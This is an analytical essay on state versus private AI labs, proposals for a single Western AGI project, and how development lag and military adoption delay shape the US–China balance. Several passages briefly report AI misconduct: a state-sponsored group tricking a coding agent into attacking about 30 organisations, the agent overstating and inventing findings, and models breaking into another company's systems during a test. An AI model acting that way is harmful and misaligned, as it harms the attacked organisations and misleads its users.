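Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and universities working alone produced one. Pilz and colleagues cite an older count in which the academic share of large machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

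But in June of every year from 2019 to 2023, a government owned the fastest AI supercomputer in the dataset. These were Summit and then Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with China's Sunway OceanLight in between. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 in those years, while the public machines were used for scientific research. A lack of computers therefore can't explain why no government built a model like GPT-3 first in that period. The machines' owners either did not think of building one or did not think it worth the machine time.

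Of the eight cases, Wu Dao best separates the effect of funding from that of state control. BAAI could afford to train a model of record size in 2021 and was still well behind private frontier labs, so a shortage of funds is a poor explanation for the gap.

The difference in resources is a much better explanation for the years since. Stanford HAI puts American public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, and private investment at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. A broader definition of AI research would raise the public figure, but no plausible definition would close the gap. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and about half of its compute that year went to research and training. The UAE's K2 Think V2 needed fewer than 2,000 comparable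 chips.

So private laboratories may lead chiefly because capital markets now outspend governments. China's record partly tests this idea. Lynch reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, yet Chinese companies trail by months. The true ratio is smaller, because China also invests through state-run funds, which put an estimated $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023. Followers can also spend less by copying. Much higher spending seems to gain only a fairly short lead, at least over a country that has good engineers and can imitate the leaders.

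Funding is also not wholly separate from state control. Investors fund private laboratories in return for a share of future profits, which Japan's trade ministry could not offer when it requested its project's budget.

### What eight cases cannot settle

Eight chosen cases cannot show that state control causes a lag. They are too few, and three come from the same country at about the same time. They are also well known, and people tend to remember state programmes that promised a great deal and disappointed.

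Governments often step in because their country is already behind, so in some cases the lag partly caused the state control. Soviet leaders adopted their 1967 resolution on computers when their own experts were warning of a huge gap, and Russia began organising sovereign models after foreign ones had taken the lead. A fair test would need a government that spent as much as the leading companies at a time when its country was not behind.

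The cases still show that none of sanctions, war or poor access to chips is necessary for a state programme to fall behind. The comparison within China is the strongest evidence here against state-run laboratories, but it is evidence only against the state owning and running them, since the same state educated the founders of the private companies that overtook them.

### The Manhattan Project and Sputnik

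Governments have led the world in other technologies. The American Manhattan Project began in 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961, ahead of a much richer United States.

Each programme had a fixed target, such as detonating a bomb or putting a satellite into orbit. Once the engineers had reached it, a rival's later improvements could not undo their success. The frontier in AI keeps moving, so a ministry that set out in 2023 to match GPT-4 and took two years to do it would have finished with a model that newer ones had already surpassed.

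The bomb and Sputnik programmes also each had a single customer. The US Army wanted a few bombs, and the Soviet military wanted a missile that could reach America. Sergei Korolev's engineers had designed the rocket that launched Sputnik to be that missile. A single customer can tell the engineers what is wrong. AI is closer to the Soviet Union's office computers than to the bomb, because most of its value comes from uses that its developers did not plan.

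Finally, the atomic bomb and satellite programmes had no commercial competitors. No company could hire away their physicists at several times their salary, and no commercial product existed that could expose a poor design by comparison. Their secrets were also easier to keep. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a powerful general-purpose tool.

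The Manhattan Project was less of a state laboratory than its reputation suggests. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. Nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would work, but the army had the money to pursue several at once, which spread the risk much as a market does. Japan's computer project, by contrast, relied on a single method.

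The Soviet Union lost its lead in space once the target was the Moon and the United States was spending heavily on Apollo. The Soviet moon rocket failed on all four test flights. But the Soviet programme lost to another government programme, so this is not evidence that private enterprise does better.

Within AI, states have done best in areas where companies saw nothing to sell. Taufer and colleagues, writing for an association of computing researchers, note that the US National Science Foundation funded Andrew Barto's work on reinforcement learning, which is now central to every leading model. They think the government should fund basic research and shared machines rather than try to compete with industry.

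The Energy Department's Genesis Mission comes closer to the old conditions, since fusion and nuclear physics have few commercial rivals, but it is still small. Its partners have committed more than $800 million in computing, models and funding, according to Banyan Hill's *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*, an investment newsletter. That is about 0.3% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

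### Proposals for one project

Several writers nonetheless want to put American or allied frontier AI into one project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at nearly all mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Project* that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed such a project.

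Their reasons differ. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts with espionage and holds that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or other access inside them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology with a few rich owners.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership of companies and allied governments under American leadership. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and later absorb the remaining projects. Partners would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield expects other countries to accept such a project more readily than one belonging to a single company or state.

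Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might turn into something like a world government, a coalition of democracies should run it under a temporary arrangement with fixed voting shares.

### What pooling compute would gain

The technical argument for one project is that it could gather chips now divided among rivals. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a model it could train. They assumed three years of spending at the share of GDP that NASA received at the peak of Apollo, 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year. Four-fifths would go on hardware, and a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year. A training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would then use

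0.8 × $244bn × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 8.64×10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ operations

The 2.2×10¹⁰ is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys, 0.4 is the share of the chips' capacity that a real run achieves, and the final 2 reflects a switch to faster 8-bit arithmetic. Training GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations, so this run would be several thousand times larger. Berg and Ho thought a national project could reach that scale about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling existing resources, without extra power or money, would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year.

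Both parts of the estimate are out of date. Epoch AI now puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, so an Apollo-sized budget would no longer exceed what companies are spending. The gain from pooling also looks smaller. The five leading American developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone had 1.7 million. Combining them would multiply the largest project's compute by 3.5. OpenAI's capacity grew by a larger factor during 2025, so pooling would add less compute than a year of ordinary growth. The project would also have to cut off the companies' customers or keep serving them, which takes about half of OpenAI's compute.

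### Competition, security and safety

Pooling would give the project a one-time gain, while the loss of competition would slow it every year. If pooling gave it a ten-month head start and it then progressed 20% more slowly than the best of several rivals would have (an invented rate, for illustration), the head start would be gone after 50 months. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and less inventive, but leaves open whether the pooled compute would make up for this. A government would also have to decide which laboratory's methods the merged project should use.

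A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could draw on the best government protection. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's defences were likely to stop even criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a hostile state. Forethought replies that one project would also be a more tempting target, and that a government could impose strict security on several companies without merging them. The Manhattan Project was a single government project, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the plutonium bomb's design to Moscow from inside Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

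A single Western project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it could slow down for safety. But competition also pushes companies to inspect each other's models and publish safety research, and merging the companies might lead China to centralise and hurry too. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared an American national project with light regulation of private companies and rated the danger of losing control of the AI as high in both. They judged that a national project would lower the risk of criminals or terrorists misusing AI from high to low, but raise the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. They want an international halt instead, so they had no reason to favour either option.

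Some of this depends on how a government designs the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no side on whether to centralise, but proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block training runs, and formal checkpoints at which work stops until staff justify continuing.

Forethought doubts that such rules would hold. It tentatively argues that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would give one organisation too much power. Rival companies limit each other's power whether or not anyone in government wants them to, but a board can restrain people only as long as they respect its decisions.

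## What a lag means for the military balance

Merging the American laboratories might produce the next model some months sooner, but the Pentagon would still take as long as before to put it to use. The balance between two armed forces depends on how long each side takes to develop a model and how long it then takes to adopt it.

### Adding the lag to the delay

Let L be the lag, in months, of the best AI that a military can obtain, and D the military's adoption delay. The AI that its units use then has an age of

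A = L + D

months, counted from the day the capability first appeared anywhere.

A follower's military uses more advanced AI than the leader's whenever its faster adoption more than makes up for the lag in development. In a hypothetical example, the follower trails by seven months, Epoch AI's average for China since 2023, and its military takes three months to adopt a new model. Its units then use AI that is 10 months behind the frontier, while the leader's military, which takes a year to adopt a model, uses AI that is 12 months behind.

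| Illustrative case | Lag | Adoption delay | Age of the AI in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with a slow military | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Follower with a quick military | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Leader that adopts models within 30 days | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Follower that loses some chips and training data | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Follower with nobody to follow | 13 | 3 | 16 |

The third row assumes that the Pentagon meets a new directive, described in a commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point, to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their release. The nine-month lag comes from Tom's Hardware's estimate of how far Chinese models may fall behind as American restrictions tighten. The 13-month lag comes from ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap if China could not learn from American laboratories. In these examples, the leader gains 11 months by speeding up its own military's adoption of AI and at most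 six by holding back its rival.

The formula gives a system's age on the day it enters service, and the system keeps ageing until someone replaces it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when the company published its weights on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was 93 days behind by 3 December. A military that replaces its model every six months adds three months to its average age, and replacing it every two years adds twelve.

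ChinaTalk would add about two months to China's lag to account for models that American companies keep in-house. Those months matter to the military balance only if the American military can use the models. It usually can't, though the National Security Agency's early use of Mythos was an exception.

### When a few months matter

A lag of a given length matters more when the frontier moves faster. On the index Raschka used, the best closed model's score rose by about seven points a month between June and December 2026. A two-month lag therefore meant a gap of roughly 14 points, which is also the difference between the best Chinese and the best American open-weight model. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would mean a gap of 28 points. Security checks and training courses would take as long as before, so slow adopters would lose the most.

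A model's age matters much less for a task that an old model already does well. Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds its targets with a network that has been public since 2020, and a newer one might add little. Age matters more for building attacks on software. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tests, while the strongest closed models averaged 20. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance, but an approved military user might. Older models also become less useful in cyber conflict because defenders can use newer ones to repair the flaws that older ones find.

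A two-month lead helps only a force that can act within those two months. An army at peace gains little from a slightly better planning tool, but a cyber unit can break into foreign networks at any time and may keep its access after the lead ends.

### What the leader can withhold

Followers stay close behind partly because they can copy, rent or buy from the leader. During 2026, American companies and officials restricted several of the ways they do this.

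The first is computing power. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips supply, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. Its sources said that Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, partly because of safeguards against distillation. They thought the new rule could delay the release until 2027. Moonshot trains largely on rented chips abroad, and expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses them all. These forecasts are anonymous, and companies with late models have an incentive to blame outside causes.

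The restrictions affect different stages of model development. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow, told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that safeguards against distillation slow post-training, the refinement of an existing model, so their effects come sooner. A chip shortage slows pretraining, which builds the next flagship. Chinese chips can't yet easily fill the gap. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT performs two quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

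The harm a ban on distillation would do to Chinese laboratories is disputed. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a stronger model's outputs give a laboratory a useful start in teaching its own model to reason, but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. Safeguards also have gaps, as ChinaTalk points out: companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the actions it takes on a customer's computer, so a rival can still learn from its programming. Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that some Chinese researchers, many with military ties, design distillation methods to escape detection.

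Companies can also release models later or not at all. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in July after its models broke into another company's systems during a test. Both companies acted for safety, but the effect on followers is the same whatever the motive. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved sensitive training to isolated computers, which makes the weights harder to steal.

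Suppose American companies delayed the release of every model by six months and Chinese developers, with nothing new to learn from, fell six months further behind. In the first example, the leader's units would then use 18-month-old AI and the follower's units 16-month-old AI. Both sides would be worse off, and the difference would still be two months. If the American military could use the models before release, its AI would be 12 months old and the follower's would still be 16. Delayed release therefore favours the leader's military only if that military gets early access. This depends on its relations with the companies, and the Pentagon has spent most of 2026 in court with one of them.

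Governments can cut off access much faster. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners working in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International customers got Fable back on 1 July. An allied headquarters that had built its planning around Fable would have gone almost three weeks without it.

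Even an adversary can temporarily use the leader's best model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The group's lag was close to zero, but only until Anthropic noticed. Access to open weights lasts longer, but a downloaded model becomes outdated if no better ones are released. China could also restrict its own developers' releases, which would leave users such as Russia's banks and phone companies with ageing copies of Qwen.

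Small components are harder to withhold than frontier models. A drone needs a single palm-sized computer, and Russia still gets American ones through Chinese dealers. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place for months, which is difficult to hide.

Withholding a technology also encourages followers to build their own version. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each paid for their own satellite navigation systems. Chan expects something similar in AI, with the gap widening in the near term but China later becoming less vulnerable to foreign suppliers. American policy has wavered. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and less than a year later the Commerce Department restricted rentals of older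 chips abroad.

### Horowitz: money and organisation

The formula takes the adoption delay as given, but the American political scientist Michael Horowitz has a theory, called adoption capacity, of what determines it. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that two factors determine how fast a military innovation spreads and who gains from it. The first is the money required, which depends mainly on the price of the hardware and whether civilian customers help pay for its development. The second is how much the organisation must change, which is greatest when an innovation alters what a military thinks its main job is or threatens its highest-ranking specialists.

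Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and used carriers to find targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could strike by itself. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy them and failed. Similarly, every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to use them together to move and concentrate an army quickly.

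Horowitz predicted that if military uses of AI stayed close to commercial ones, they would spread quickly and the first user would gain little. If they depended on secret military research, or on computing that only the richest could afford, the first user would keep its advantage for longer. Both predictions have partly come true. Training a frontier model is beyond nearly every country, but an army can download a slightly older one for free and run it on a few chips. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects first-mover advantages to be limited in most uses and organisational change to be the obstacle for established militaries.

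Project Maven fits Horowitz's theory, since it threatened nobody's status and reached the field in eight months. By contrast, the US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land on a carrier without a pilot. Horowitz also thinks that armed forces must promote experts in a new technology to adopt it. Captain Kyle Dotterrer reports in the Modern War Institute commentary that graduates of the Army's AI Scholars programme have worse promotion records than the rest of the Army. He has a personal interest because he was in the programme's first group, but he describes the obstacle Horowitz predicted.

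The Pentagon's chatbots are harder for the theory to explain. They were cheap and did not threaten fighter pilots' careers, yet it took three years to give all staff access, largely because of security approvals and contracts. Paperwork could be counted as an organisational barrier, but if every cause of delay counts as one, no evidence could disprove the theory. Horowitz himself warns that it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried.

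Another objection concerns money. Ruzic argues that sanctions and shortages pushed Russia to build cheap drones and improve them within weeks, while American programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Horowitz can answer that his theory already predicts the spread of cheap hardware. Still, Ruzic's evidence suggests that a large budget may lengthen the delay if it lets a military keep asking for something better.

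War may also change a military's capacity to adopt new technology. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* describes the neorealist view that states adopt innovations because they fear for their survival, and cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example of how a crisis can speed up doctrinal change. A forecast based on the PLA's or the Pentagon's peacetime habits could therefore be badly wrong a year into a war.

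### Ding: broad diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on a country's whole economy. *Engines of power*, which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, compares AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that changed many parts of warfare at once. Such a technology spreads slowly, affects many separate military innovations, and provides much of its military benefit indirectly, by making industry more productive. The advantage therefore goes to militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. Ding and Dafoe think money, culture and organisational capital can explain who adopts a narrower innovation, such as the aircraft carrier, but are less useful for explaining who adopts a technology this broad.

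If they are right, the date on which a laboratory first reaches a capability matters less than the number of engineers, suppliers and repair shops that know how to use it. Soviet computing supports this view. The BESM-6 had a good processor, but the Soviet Union had 5,500 computers and few people who could put them to work. Beijing's plan to spread AI through 90% of six key areas by 2030 also fits this view better than a race for the best model would.

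Ding's theory is about long periods, and a war might come before the technology has spread. Russia has a weak AI industry but uses recognition software on thousands of drones. Ding could reply that drones are one narrow use, outside the scope of his theory, but a narrow use can still matter in combat. The theory also depends on the military having access to the industrial base. The United States probably has the strongest AI industry in the world, but its Defense Department has barred itself from using one of the leading developers.

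Both theories imply that the delay deserves at least as much attention as the lag, but they differ on the remedy. Horowitz's theory points to promotions and command structures, and Ding's to schools, factories and civilian engineers.

### Is the United States ahead of China?

Dotterrer's commentary used the word "commanding" for the American lead over China in national infrastructure and investment. He counted more than 4,000 American data centres against about 400 Chinese ones, without accounting for their size, and found that the largest American cloud companies spent five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. He argued that these advantages were less decisive than they looked. In the spring of 2026, Military Times reported instead that American forces had a "commanding" AI lead, and described the commentary as a Modern War Institute study.

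The better evidence for a large American lead comes from China. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Military Times that Chinese academics openly write that China cannot currently close the overall gap in military AI. The Party gives these scholars little reason to exaggerate the PLA's weakness, although describing a gap may help them win research money. Yi attributes the gap to the PLA's shortage of data from real operations and to its centralised command, which conflicts with the quick local decisions that AI makes possible. American forces have also used Maven in a major war, while the PLA has only exercises to draw on.

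Other analysts see Chinese advantages in particular areas. Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan says the PLA has overtaken the American military in AI for drone swarms, and mentions the drone carriers it already has in service. In January a PLA institution tested a swarm in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones, according to Chinese state television. The report is weak evidence of combat ability, because the broadcaster chose what to show and nobody is known to have jammed the drones. China's strength in making robots and batteries is a better reason to expect it to do well with swarms, since swarms need many cheap machines.

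A third group thinks that neither side will keep any lead for long. Dotterrer argues that ideas now cross borders within weeks through papers and open weights, so the advantage goes to whoever fields them fastest. He cites a three-month lag for open-weight models and notes that developers adapted Meta's leaked LLaMA within weeks in 2023. According to The Decoder's summary, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by the CSET researchers who studied the PLA's procurement, similarly describes Washington and Beijing as driving each other on, with advantages that may be hard to win and short-lived. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* remarks that American firms have far more resources and still can't pull away.

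Nearly all of this third body of evidence concerns models, which are easier to copy than a trained staff, a secure network or a decade of sensor recordings. The restrictions of late 2026 will also test whether ideas and chips keep flowing, as Dotterrer assumes. The three positions are compatible if the United States is ahead overall in using AI, China leads or soon will in some cheap, mass-produced hardware, and any lead that rests only on a better model lasts less than a year. That seems the most likely reading, though a single war could overturn it.

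### Ways to misjudge a rival

Analysts know a country's lag to within a few months, but they know very little about how long a foreign military takes to adopt new models. If China's lag is four to eight months and the PLA's adoption delay is three to 24 months (a range invented for illustration), the PLA's AI is seven to 32 months behind the frontier, and most of that uncertainty comes from the adoption delay.

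An analyst who treats the PLA's RFPs as a list of what it already has ignores the delay between requesting a system and fielding it, and will overrate the PLA. Qian describes two related errors in the American debate, mistaking resources for useful capabilities and mistaking single examples for the whole picture. The "missile gap" was an example of the first. In 1957 the US Air Force looked at what Soviet factories could produce and predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, according to Minval Politika's summary of a Foreign Policy article. Overrating a rival in this way can lead a government to relax its own safeguards to match a capability the rival doesn't have.

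Judging a rival by its laboratories leads analysts to underestimate its military. GigaChat trails American models by about 15 months, and an analyst who looked only at chatbot rankings in 2023 might have dismissed Russian military AI, although Lancet drones were already attacking Ukrainian crews. A military can also look weak because its suppliers are too small to be well known.

Fear of falling behind can also lead a military to field systems that don't work. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy declares that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. The formula at the start of this section seems to support that view because it counts every month of delay as a loss, including months spent on testing. If a 12-month delay consists of eight months of paperwork and four of tests (again invented figures),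 cutting the paperwork gives a military newer AI at no extra risk, but cutting the tests too gives it AI that nobody has checked.

Those checks matter even for the newest models. The Chinese group that misused Anthropic's agent had to verify the agent's work by hand because it overstated its findings and made some up. An officer under fire has less time for such checks. The CSET researchers add that some decision systems rely on public information, so an enemy could mislead them by flooding social media with false signals or disrupting commercial satellite images. In a crisis, such deception might cause a rival's software to warn of an attack that wasn't coming.
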